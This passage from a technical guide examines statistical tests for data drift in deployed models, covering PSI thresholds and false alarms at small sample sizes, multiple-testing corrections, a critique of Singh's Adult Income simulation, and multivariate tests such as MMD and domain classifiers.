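Two samples from the same population never match perfectly, and the PSI cannot be negative, so sampling error always pushes it above zero. The amount follows from an approximation. When P_j is close to q_j, ln(P_j/q_j) is close to (P_j − q_j)/q_j, and the PSI is close to

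Σ (P_j − q_j)² / q_j

If the reference shares are exact, this is the chi-squared statistic divided by m, the number of current rows. Yurdakul and Naranjo, whose result Ba builds on, covered the general case, where the reference shares are estimated from n rows. Without drift, the PSI then approximately follows (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins.

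With ten bins, the chi-squared variable has nine degrees of freedom and a mean of 9. If a lender compares 100 applicants with a very large reference, the multiplier is 0.01, so the PSI averages 0.09 when nothing has changed. About 35% of such checks give a PSI above 0.1. A test at the 5% level needs a cut-off of 16.9 × 0.01 = 0.169. If the reference also has only 100 rows, the multiplier doubles and the average PSI rises to 0.18. About 83% of checks then exceed 0.1, and 19% exceed 0.25, the level at which Lewis advises the bank to consider a new model.

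The same calculation for other numbers of bins, always with 100 current rows and no drift, gives these figures.

| Bins | Reference rows | Average PSI | Checks above 0.1 | Correct 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.08 | 29% | 0.190 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 6% | 0.104 |
| 5 | Very large | 0.04 | 4% | 0.095 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.338 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 43% | 0.186 |
| 10 | Very large | 0.09 | 35% | 0.169 |
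| 20 | 100 | 0.38 | Over 99% | 0.603 |
| 20 | Very large | 0.19 | 95% | 0.301 |

A bank can keep the 0.1 threshold with a hundred applicants if it uses five bins and at least 1,000 reference rows. The lender's PSI of 0.126 is significant against a very large reference (p = 0.013), but not against a reference of 100 rows with 20 in each band (p = 0.18).

The false alarms disappear at larger sample sizes. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million samples without drift at each of several sizes from 1,000 upwards, using ten equal bins and exact reference shares, and none had an index of 0.1 or more.

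Potgieter and colleagues ran a similar simulation for small samples and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25. With 50 cases and ten bins, it did so in 24% of samples without drift. With 100 cases it did so in 0.9%, about three times as often as the chi-squared approximation predicts, so the true cut-offs at this size are a little higher than those in the table. They also simulated a population whose true PSI was 0.1. With 100 cases, 25% of samples reached 0.25, but with 500 cases almost none did. They count this as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That seems unfair to Lewis, since a true PSI of 0.1 is at the bottom of the range that warrants investigation, and a bank should not rebuild a model because of it. The rule's actual fault is that it gives false alarms in small samples.

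Potgieter and colleagues cite risk reports from three South African banking groups with portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. Their own data, from a large financial services provider in the same country, include a portfolio of 50 borrowers in five bands, with ten expected in each. Counts of 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 give a PSI of 0.227, while counts of 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14 give a PSI of 0.310. Moving one borrower therefore changes the advice from investigating the model to rebuilding it.

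The correct cut-off fixes the false alarms, but the PSI is still a weak test for the most common kind of shift. If a normally distributed score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the true PSI with ten bins is about 0.04, less than half of what chance alone produces in a hundred rows. With a very large reference, a PSI test at the 5% level detects this shift roughly 21% of the time, compared with the 38% and 52% given earlier for the KS test and the z-test. The PSI ignores the order of the bins, so its power doesn't improve when all the movement is in one direction.

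### Empty bins

If a bin is empty in only one of the two samples, the PSI is infinite, because the formula then takes the logarithm of zero or divides by zero. This happened to du Pisanie and colleagues in their critical review, even with 10,000 simulated customers. Their highest band of outstanding debt had no customers at development and a few at review, so the PSI was infinite even though the attribute's distribution had not changed.

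The problem is more common at a hundred rows. The same simulated portfolio records each applicant's home province, with shares from 40% for Gauteng to 2% for the Free State. A hundred new applicants drawn from exactly that mix will include no one from at least one of the nine provinces about 21% of the time.

Analysts handle an empty bin in several ways, which give different PSI values. Suppose the bin held 2% of the reference sample. Leaving out its term, as Potgieter and colleagues' formula does, adds nothing to the PSI. Treating the bin as though it held half an applicant adds 0.021. Replacing the zero share with 0.0001 adds 0.105, which is enough to cross Lewis's lower threshold even if every other bin matches exactly.

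Merging bins is safer, but it can hide a change. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an extreme case in which ten bins holding 10% each shift to alternating shares of 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, but merging the bins in adjacent pairs reduces it to zero.

### Finding a cut-off by simulation

The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when bins are nearly empty. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a procedure that avoids this approximation, works for any measure of difference, and requires only the reference shares and the size of the current sample.

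1. Draw m imaginary customers at random, using the reference shares as the probabilities of falling into each bin, and compute the share of the draw in each bin.
2. Calculate the PSI between these shares and the reference shares.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the results from smallest to largest.
5. For a 5% test, take the 9,500th value as the cut-off.

The p-value of an observed PSI is the fraction of simulated PSIs that are at least as large. Du Pisanie and Visagie used this method with ten buckets and found a 5% cut-off of about 17/m, which matches the chi-squared formula.

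Like Evidently's chi-squared test, the procedure treats the reference shares as exact. If they come from only 100 rows, the cut-off for ten bins gives a false alarm about half the time. Simulating a reference sample as well in step 1 corrects this. Too many empty bins also make the test useless. In the province example, 21% of the simulated values are infinite, so the 5% cut-off is infinite too, and no real sample can exceed it. Merging the small provinces first solves this.

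### Thresholds on the size of the change

With large samples, simulated cut-offs flag trivial changes, as the KS test did with the change to 50.5% male. At 100,000 customers and ten buckets, the 5% cut-off for the PSI is 0.00017. Du Pisanie and Visagie found that a test with that cut-off almost always rejects a population in which one bucket has fallen from 10% to 9.5% and another has risen from 10% to 10.5%. Their paper and the later critical review therefore propose thresholds on the size of the change, using three measures that are easier to interpret than the PSI. The table applies each measure to the lender's five score bands. Its last column gives each measure's typical value for 100 rows when there is no drift and the reference is exact.

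| Measure | Formula | Lender's value | Suggested threshold | Typical value, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect size | Σ q_j · \|P_j − q_j\| / √(q_j(1 − q_j)) | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Overlap | Σ min(q_j, P_j) | 86% | None | 92% |
| Maximum relative change | max \|P_j − q_j\| / q_j | 50% | 20% in the worked examples | About 30% |

Overlap is the easiest to explain to a manager, as in "86% of the applicants are distributed as before". But all three measures vary by chance, as the PSI does. With ten equal buckets and 100 rows, at least one bucket will differ from its expected share by more than 20% of that share in over 99% of samples without drift. Du Pisanie and Visagie recommend simulated cut-offs for the maximum relative change in smaller samples. They simulate from the most distorted mix that the bank would still accept, here buckets alternating between 8% and 12%, and take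 the 95th percentile of the maximum relative change. The cut-off is 22% for 100,000 customers and 43% for 1,000, and would be higher for 100.

Fixed thresholds also miss changes that matter. In another of du Pisanie and colleagues' simulations, five percentage points of customers moved between groups in six of the ten attributes. The average estimated risk of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, or seven or eight more expected defaults per thousand customers. Yet the PSIs of all six attributes were below 0.025. An effect-size threshold of 0.1 flagged only two of the six, and the authors lowered it to 0.05 for this example, which worked because they knew which attributes had moved.

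Ba gives two further examples meant to show that the thresholds overlook important drift, but only the second holds up. In the first, Ba reports a PSI of 0.061 for 3,000 messages to a bank's chatbot, but the listed shares give 0.20, which Lewis's rule would flag for investigation. In the second, with 5,000 messages in each week, the share of balance inquiries rose from 25% to 33%, but the PSI was only 0.036.

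Potgieter and colleagues try to build a tolerance into the test. The bank chooses the largest change it would accept in any bin's share, and the method computes Σ (P_j − q_j)² / q_j, the chi-squared version of the PSI. The status is red if the result is above the 95th percentile for a population at the edge of the tolerance, and green if it is below the 10th percentile for a population shifted by twice the tolerance. Otherwise it is amber.

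This would solve both problems if the bank set its tolerance on business grounds. But the recommended tolerance is a multiple of the standard error of a bin's share, so it shrinks as the sample grows. It is four percentage points for 50 borrowers in five bands and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty bands. The sample size then cancels out of the calculation, which leaves an ordinary chi-squared test with unusual significance levels. With their settings for the bank data and ten equal bins, an unchanged population gets an amber or red status about 8% of the time, while it exceeds Lewis's threshold of 0.1 in 35% of samples of a hundred applicants. With five bins, the rates are about 45% for their settings and 4% for Lewis's threshold.

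### Divergence tests for binned data

A divergence is a measure of the difference between two distributions. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P_j · ln(P_j/q_j), measured in nats. The PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the current sample and the reference, so for small changes it is about twice either one.

To decide whether drift has occurred, Ba recommends the G-test, a likelihood-ratio test that works with counts:

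G = 2 Σ O · ln(O / E)

The sum covers every bin in both samples. O is the observed count and E is the count expected if the two samples had the same mix, as in the chi-squared test. With no drift, G follows the same chi-squared distribution as the rescaled PSI. For the lender's bands with a 100-row reference, G is 6.2, with p = 0.18, the same p-value as for the PSI. In Ba's simulations with five categories and 100 rows on each side, both tests had a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. An empty cell adds zero to G, but the rule of thumb about small counts still applies to G's p-value. Ba also recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for tables with small categories because it stays finite, but the same caution applies to its p-value.

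To measure the size of a drift, Ba divides an estimated divergence by its standard error to get a Z-statistic, then uses it to build a confidence interval. Ba simulated the power of these methods with 1,000 rows in each sample and five categories. The simulations covered diffuse drift, which was spread across the categories, and tail drift, which was concentrated in one category that held 5% of the reference sample. The Rényi divergence of order 2, ln Σ P_j²/q_j, gives more weight than KL divergence to categories whose share has grown several-fold.

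| True divergence (nats) | Diffuse: G-test | Diffuse: KL | Tail: KL | Tail: Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11% | 9% | – | – |
| 0.01 | 28% | 26% | – | – |
| 0.02 | 69% | 68% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 51% | 78% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

The choice of divergence hardly matters for diffuse drift, where the Rényi figures are within a point of the KL ones. For tail drift the Rényi statistic detects up to twice as much. It is unclear how much of that advantage is real, because Ba does not report how often the Z-statistics raise false alarms. Ba also warns that they are not valid 5% tests when nothing has changed, because the standard error formula then gives zero. The G-test does not have this problem, but the tail simulation does not include it.

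The diffuse figures for the G-test look too low. Ba's own formula for the test's power gives about 39%, 72% and 97% in the first three rows, where the simulation gives 11%, 28% and 69%. The formula is standard, so it is probably more reliable.

With 100 rows on each side, the G-test needs a divergence ten times as large for the same power, so by the formula it would detect a drift of 0.05 nats (a PSI of about 0.1) only 39% of the time. Identifying which categories have changed takes even more data. Ba put a drift of 0.05 nats into two of the five categories and used each category's contribution to G to find them. With 500 rows on each side, this identified exactly the right pair 61% of the time.

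## A month of monitoring with no drift: the Adult Income simulation

The false-alarm rates given so far are for a single test. A monitoring system tests every column every day, so a lender monitoring 14 columns runs 420 tests in a 30-day month. Singh (2026) simulated months like this in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* to measure how often five common detectors raise an alarm when the data has not drifted.

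The simulation used Adult Income, a standard set of US census records with 14 features, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Dropping rows with missing values leaves about 30,000. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the same data as the reference, so any alarm was false. Batches ranged from 50 to 500 rows, and Singh repeated each 30-day run with five random seeds, giving 150 simulated days per setting.

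The PSI and the KS test were introduced earlier. Here the PSI uses ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, and the KS test uses the 5% level. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all columns at once and shuffle the data 100 times to judge whether the difference is significant. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and raises an alarm if the classifier does so well enough. The table gives the average number of alarm days out of 30.

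| Detector | 50 rows | 100 rows | 150 rows | 200 rows | 300 rows | 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Singh concludes that the PSI is unsuitable below about 200 rows and that the KS test is a reliable default. But neither the high PSI counts nor the low KS counts match theoretical predictions.

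### How false alarms add up

If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With fourteen independent tests a day, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, so at least one occurs on 51% of days, or about 15 days in a 30-day month. Even a single test a day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in the month.

Columns in real data are rarely independent. Adult Income records education twice, as a label and as a number, and false alarms on two such columns tend to fall on the same days. This overlap lowers the expected number of alarm days, but if every test's actual false-alarm rate is 5%, that number cannot fall below the 1.5 days expected from a single test.

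Too many false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to distrust or ignore warnings because most need no action. The term comes from hospitals. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites a study by Bonafide and colleagues, which found that only 10–20% of clinical alarms require any intervention. Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems report the same problem. One engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) spoke of colleagues "getting bombed with these alerts", and the interviewers found that people silenced alerts as a result and so risked missing real drops in performance.

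The hospital figure is easy to reproduce with drift tests. Suppose one of 14 columns shifts by 0.3 standard deviations on three days of the month, and the monitor runs a z-test on each column with 100 rows and a very large reference. It will raise an alarm on about 14 of the 27 normal days and on nearly all of the three days with a shift, so only about one alarm day in six has a real shift.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three ways to limit false alarms over time. An analyst can require a minimum average time until the first false alarm, called the average run length. For 14 independent tests a day at 5%, the average run length is two days. The analyst can instead cap the probability of any false alarm within a fixed period, such as a month, or over the whole life of the monitor. A test repeated daily at a fixed level cannot meet the lifetime cap, because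 it will eventually raise a false alarm, so that cap requires an anytime-valid test.

### What a correction costs at a hundred rows

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14 columns, the threshold for each becomes 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The probability of at least one false alarm in a day is then at most 5%, whether or not the columns are independent. Keeping that probability at or below 5% for the whole month requires a divisor of 420 and a threshold of 0.00012.

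The price is power. These figures are for z-tests on normal columns with 100 current rows and a very large reference.

| Threshold per test | False-alarm days in 30 | Chance of any false alarm in the month | Power against a 0.2 shift | Power against a 0.3 shift | Smallest shift found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no correction) | 15 | Practically 100% | 52% | 85% | 0.28 |
| 0.0036 (corrected for columns) | 1.5 | 78% | 18% | 53% | 0.38 |
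| 0.00012 (corrected for columns and days) | 0.05 | 5% | 3% | 20% | 0.47 |

Correcting for 14 columns cuts the power against a 0.2 shift from 52% to 18%. Reaching 80% power takes about 350 rows with the correction, compared with 200 without it. In the example with three abnormal days, though, the correction raises the share of alarm days that coincide with a real shift, from one in six to more than half.

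If the 0.2 shift persists for a week, seven daily tests at the 0.0036 threshold will detect it about 75% of the time. Pooling the same seven batches into one test of 700 rows detects it 99% of the time, and testing weekly produces far fewer false alarms than testing daily. However, a large, sudden change may go unnoticed until the end of the week. A team with a hundred rows a day can run both tests, with a very strict daily threshold for large changes.

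The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged columns. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 2 × 0.05/K, the third with 3 × 0.05/K, and so on. The procedure flags the column with the largest p-value that falls below its limit, along with every column that has a smaller p-value.

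Ba gives an example with 50 columns, where the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The sixth p-value, 0.002, is below its limit of 0.006, and no later p-value is below its limit, so the procedure flags six columns. Bonferroni would flag five, because the first five p-values are all 0.0001 or smaller. Ba mistakenly says it would flag only one.

Ba also simulated 20 columns, five of which had drifted, with 1,000 rows in each sample. Benjamini–Hochberg found 91% of the drifted columns, and 4.8% of the columns it flagged were false alarms. Bonferroni found 61%, with 0.1% false alarms. Theory predicts that Benjamini–Hochberg will find more drifted columns than Bonferroni and raise more false alarms. Without any correction, Ba reports that 26% of flagged columns were false alarms. That looks too high, since 15 unchanged columns give 0.75 false alarms on average against five true ones, an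 average share of about 11%.

In a month without drift, the procedure has no advantage over Bonferroni. Every flag is false, so holding the false-discovery rate at 5% is the same as holding the chance of any alarm that day at 5%. The smallest p-value is also compared with the same threshold as under Bonferroni, so the procedure offers little help when only one column drifts. It is useful when several columns drift together and the analyst wants to know which ones.

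Alibi Detect offers both corrections, but applies them only to its result for the whole table. According to Seldon, it does not correct results for individual columns. With 14 columns, a dashboard that colours drifted columns red will therefore show at least one red column on about half of all normal days. By default, Evidently reports drift in the table only if half the columns have drifted. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, this rule will almost never give a false alarm, but it will also never report a drift confined to age.

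### Why the KS counts are too low

With 100 rows, Singh's KS test raised one alarm in 150 simulated days, an average of 0.2 days out of 30. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a single test would be expected to raise an alarm on 1.5 days out of 30, and at least one of fourteen independent tests would do so on about 15.

Ties explain part of the gap. Singh replaced each category with a whole number and ran the KS test on all columns, but the usual p-values are too large for columns with few distinct values. For example, about two thirds of the people in Adult Income are men. With 100 rows, the KS test raises an alarm only if the sample's share of men is off by 13.6 points. That is 2.9 standard errors, so a false alarm occurs about 0.4% of the time instead of 5%. More than nine people in ten have no capital gains, so a false alarm on that column is almost impossible. Adding up these rates over the 14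 columns gives a false alarm on roughly 13% of days, or about four days a month.

Four days is still far more than 0.2. One column, a census sampling weight with thousands of different values, should alone give 1.5.

The remaining gap disappears if the "standard" test already included the Bonferroni correction. With a threshold of 0.0036 per column, and allowing for ties, the expected count is about 0.24 days out of 30, close to Singh's average KS count of 0.22 over the ten batch sizes. Singh's "Bonferroni" rows are also identical to the "standard" ones at every batch size for KS, MMD and LSDD, whereas a change of threshold would have removed most of the alarms.

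The MMD and LSDD results suggest the same conclusion. Each test runs once a day, so at the 5% level each should give a false alarm on 1.5 days a month. At a threshold of 0.0036, a test based on 100 shuffles raises an alarm only if the real difference exceeds all 100 shuffled ones, which happens by chance once in 101 days, or 0.3 days a month. Singh's averages are 0.18 days for MMD and 0.34 for LSDD. The simplest explanation is that both sets of rows contain corrected results. Alibi Detect's automatic correction could also explain the KS results, since Singh lists that library among the software used. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024), which compares Evidently, NannyML and Alibi Detect, warns that the same KS test can give different results in different tools because they calibrate significance differently.

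Singh also gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, which would be right for seven columns. With 14 columns it should be about 0.0036. The KS counts fit 0.0036 better, since 0.007 would give about 0.5 alarm days, so the error may be only in the text.

Singh's recommendation to use the KS test by default for small batches therefore holds if the tests are corrected. An analyst who runs 14 uncorrected tests should expect several false alarms a month, and up to 15 if the columns are continuous. The correction does generally reduce false alarms substantially, as the paper claims, but the paper's tables do not show this. They also give no detection rates for corrected tests, so the paper has no measurements to support its claim that correction reduces sensitivity.

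The abstract also mentions "persistent fluctuations" in the KS, MMD and LSDD counts across batch sizes. The counts range from zero to three alarms in 150 days, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

### Why the PSI counts are too high

By the chi-squared approximation, a column without drift has a PSI above 0.2 about 1.8% of the time, given ten equal bins, 100 rows and a very large reference sample. The same calculation for 14 independent columns gives the following numbers of alarm days.

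| Rows per day | Predicted PSI alarm days in 30 | Singh's count |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | Under 0.01 | 1.6 |

Potgieter and colleagues' simulation revealed error in the approximation, but even tripling the rate per column to allow for it would give only about 16 days at 100 rows, so something else must be adding to Singh's PSI.

Rare categories are a likely cause of the false alarms. In Adult Income, 91% of people were born in the United States, and about 40 other countries share the remaining 9%, most with less than 0.3% each. Such a column cannot be divided into the ten equal-frequency bins Singh describes. If the software made each country a bin and replaced every empty share with 0.0001, the PSI for this column alone would average about 0.24 at 100 rows without any drift, 0.19 at 150 and 0.15 at 200. A threshold of 0.2 would then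 produce alarms on most days at 100 rows, somewhat under half of days at 150 and few days at 200, as in Singh's results. Other ways of handling empty bins could have a similar effect. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) also found high false-positive rates for detectors that compare data distributions on datasets with categorical features.

Singh is right to warn against using a fixed PSI threshold on small batches. At 50 rows, there would in theory be an alarm every day even without drift. But the 200-row limit depends on the columns, the number of bins and the threshold, so it is not a general rule. At 100 rows, with rare categories merged and five equal bins per column, PSI would exceed 0.2 on only about 0.2 days in 30 under the chi-squared approximation.

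### A shift in age

In a separate scenario, Singh shifted only the age column, by 5 to 20 years, phasing the change in over ten days. The standard deviation of age in Adult Income is about 13 years, so even the smallest final shift is nearly 0.4 standard deviations. The detection rate is the share of days in the drift period with an alarm. Singh reports results for 200 rows a day but not for 100.

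| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | False-alarm days in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% | 0.2 |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% | 1.6 |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 0.2–0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% | 0 |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–0.4 |

These rates understate how well a detector handles the full shift, because the first days of the period contain only a small part of it, so the time to the first alarm is more informative. The KS test took an average of 7.4 days to raise an alarm for the 5-year shift, 4.2 days for 10 years, 2.2 for 15 and 2.0 for 20. If the shift grew evenly, age had moved by 3.3 to 4.2 years by the first alarm, or about 0.3 standard deviations. At 100 rows the critical gap for the KS test is about 1.4 times as wide, so the shift would have to reach five or six years to give a similar chance of an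 alarm.

The PSI detected the smallest shift more often than the KS test, but it also gave eight times as many false alarms, so the comparison favours it unfairly. MMD never detected anything. Singh attributes this to the default kernel settings, and differences in scale may also have contributed, since the sampling weight runs into the hundreds of thousands and age only into the tens. When only one column changes, a test of that column has an advantage over tests of all 14, and a change spread across many columns could reverse the ranking.

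### Other measurements of false alarms

Singh's daily batches were random draws from the reference data, so they had no weekend effects, repeat customers or seasons. Real data would probably trigger more alarms. Evidence from working systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

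Two recent simulations count false alarms for detectors that monitor a model's error rate and so need outcomes. Their results differ for DDM, a widely used detector of this kind. In Oda's simulation, DDM at its default settings raised a false alarm in 80% of the 20,000-row streams without drift, and no sensitivity setting Oda tried removed the false alarms. But Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and placed DDM among those that limit false alarms effectively.

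Iovine and colleagues' own results suggest why. On a single stream, DDM gave a false alarm about every 1,400 rows when it monitored one kind of decision tree, and about every 238,000 rows when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier. In batches of 100 rows, those rates are one false alarm in about 14 batches and one in about 2,400. A false-alarm rate published for one of these detectors is therefore a poor guide to its rate with another model.

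The average time between false alarms depends on the length of the stream and is undefined if there are fewer than two false alarms. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) instead count false alarms per fixed number of rows. They also tune each detector on six datasets and test it on a seventh, because choosing settings on the test data would overstate the detector's performance.

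A team can run Singh's experiment on its own table by drawing batches of 100 from the reference data and counting the alarms. This would have exposed a column such as native country before deployment. Zero alarms in 150 simulated days is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2% a day, or about seven a year. Thresholds tuned this way may also fail on new data. Oda tuned one detector until it gave no false alarms on a set of simulated streams without drift, but it then gave false alarms on two of five new streams.

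## Testing all columns together: detection rates from 10 to 10,000 samples

Testing one column at a time cannot detect a change in the relationship between columns. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income and the size of the loan they want. In the reference data, people with higher incomes tend to want larger loans (correlation 0.6). A year later they tend to want smaller ones (correlation −0.6), but the distributions of income and loan size are each unchanged. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on either column will therefore raise an alarm only as often as it would without drift, however many rows there are.

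The change matters to the lender. If both columns are normally distributed and each is measured in standard deviations from its average, the share of applicants whose loan exceeds their income by more than 1.5 standard deviations rises from about 5% to about 20%.

A hundred rows are enough to detect this change if the analyst knows which two columns to test. Applicants who are above the median on both columns, or below it on both, make up 70% of the reference data and 30% of the new data. But a table with 14 columns has 91 pairs. With 100 new rows, a very large reference and a correction for 91 tests, a pair's correlation must move from zero to about 0.41 for a test to have 80% power, compared with 0.28 for a single pair chosen in advance. Changes can also involve three or more columns at once, so statisticians have developed tests that compare whole rows.

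### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that gives every pair of rows a similarity score. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / γ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two rows. The bandwidth γ sets how far apart two rows can be and still count as similar, and a common rule sets it to the median distance between rows. The squared MMD is then

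MMD² = (average similarity of two reference rows) + (average similarity of two current rows) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference row and a current row)

If nothing has changed, current rows are as similar to the reference rows as the reference rows are to each other, so the result is close to zero.

In an extreme version of the lender's case, income is coded 0 for low and 1 for high, and loan size is coded 0 for small and 1 for large. Half the reference applicants are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), while half the current applicants are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0). With γ = 1, two rows have a similarity of 1 if they agree on both columns, 0.37 if they differ on one and 0.14 if they differ on both. Two random rows from the same dataset agree on both columns or differ on both, equally often, so their average similarity is 0.57. A reference row and a current row always differ on exactly one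 column, so their similarity is 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, even though neither column's own distribution has changed. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the test will eventually detect any change given enough rows.

Samples from the same distribution also give values slightly different from zero, and the analyst needs to know how large a value chance can produce. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the usual answer, the permutation test that also works for rare categories:

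1. Compute MMD² for the real samples.
2. Pool all the rows, shuffle them, and call the first n "reference" and the remaining m "current".
3. Compute MMD² for these shuffled samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. For a test at the 5% level, raise an alarm if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Shuffling removes any systematic difference between the two groups, so the test keeps its false-alarm rate at any sample size. This requires independent rows, so if one patient has five rows, the analyst should keep them together when shuffling.

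### A classifier that tells old rows from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell reference rows from current rows. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and counts how many of the remaining rows it labels correctly. People call this a domain classifier or a classifier two-sample test, and Singh's adversarial validation is a version of it. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With 100 rows in each sample, 100 rows remain for testing. Guessing gets 59 or more of them right about 4% of the time, so the analyst raises an alarm at 59 or more.

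The split is necessary because a flexible classifier can correctly label the rows it was trained on whether or not there is drift. With a hundred current rows, the split leaves only 50 for training and 50 for testing, which makes drift much harder to detect. If one normally distributed column has shifted and the classifier has learned the best possible rule for detecting it, the classifier still needs a true accuracy of about 63% to reach the threshold four times in five, which requires a shift of 0.64 standard deviations. A z-test that uses all 100 rows on each side needs a shift of only 0.40. A real classifier trained on so few rows will do worse than the ideal one.

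Methods that learn a kernel from the data have the same difficulty. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) explains that choosing the kernel on the rows used for the test causes far too many false alarms, while choosing it on a small separate set leads to overfitting.

One advantage of a domain classifier is that it can help explain an alarm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) obtained true labels for the cases that the classifier most confidently classified as new, then measured the deployed model's accuracy on them. This is an easy check for harm if someone can supply the labels, which a lender cannot do for loans made last week.

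### Testing the model's own scores

Black-box shift detection tests the deployed model's outputs instead of its input columns. The analyst runs the model on the current rows and on reference rows held out from training, then compares the two sets of scores with a KS test. If the model outputs only classes, a chi-squared test replaces the KS test. The method is called "black-box" because it doesn't require knowing how the model works.

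Rabanser and colleagues took the idea from Lipton, Wang and Smola's work on label shift. Suppose a model predicts default for 60% of people who will default and 20% of people who will repay. If defaults rise from 6% to 12%, the share of predicted defaults rises from 22.4% to 24.8%. Any label shift changes this share as long as the model flags defaulters and repayers at different rates. But with a hundred rows, a test on the share would detect this doubling of defaults only about 10% of the time.

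The method also responds to other changes that affect the scores. If a model's score depends on the gap between loan size and income, the flipped correlation doubles the spread of the scores, but the KS test often misses a change in spread with only a hundred rows. A shift in columns the model doesn't use leaves the scores unchanged, which is usually an advantage. Like the other feature tests, this method cannot detect pure concept drift.

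### What the tests detected on images

*Failing Loudly* compared all of these approaches and is still a common reference point, but its data were images. It used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. It simulated ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotated or enlarged images, adversarial changes designed to fool the model, and the removal of images from one class. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and each experiment ran on five random splits of the data. The table shows the percentage of shifts that each test detected at the 5% level, by the number of new images.

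| Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one at a time (KS) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, jointly (MMD) | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Model's scores (KS) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's predicted classes (chi-squared) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The scores gave the highest detection rate at every sample size shown, and keeping only the predicted class halved the rate at 100 images. The authors were surprised that separate tests on each pixel did about as well as the joint test, despite the Bonferroni correction for hundreds or thousands of tests. They did not run MMD on 10,000 images because the computation it needs grows with the square of the sample size.

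These averages depend on the mix of shifts, and the size of the shift matters more than the choice of test. These are the detection rates for the best method, the KS test on the model's scores.

| Size of shift | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |

One of the large shifts was a sample containing only images of the digit zero, some of them distorted, which the test detected every time with 20 or more images. Among the small shifts, the test detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. It detected a small label shift, the removal of images from one class, 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Detection also depended on the share of images affected. With 100 images, the test detected 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the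 images and 64% of those that affected all of them.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced the results for three of the tests, including the KS test on raw pixels and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average.

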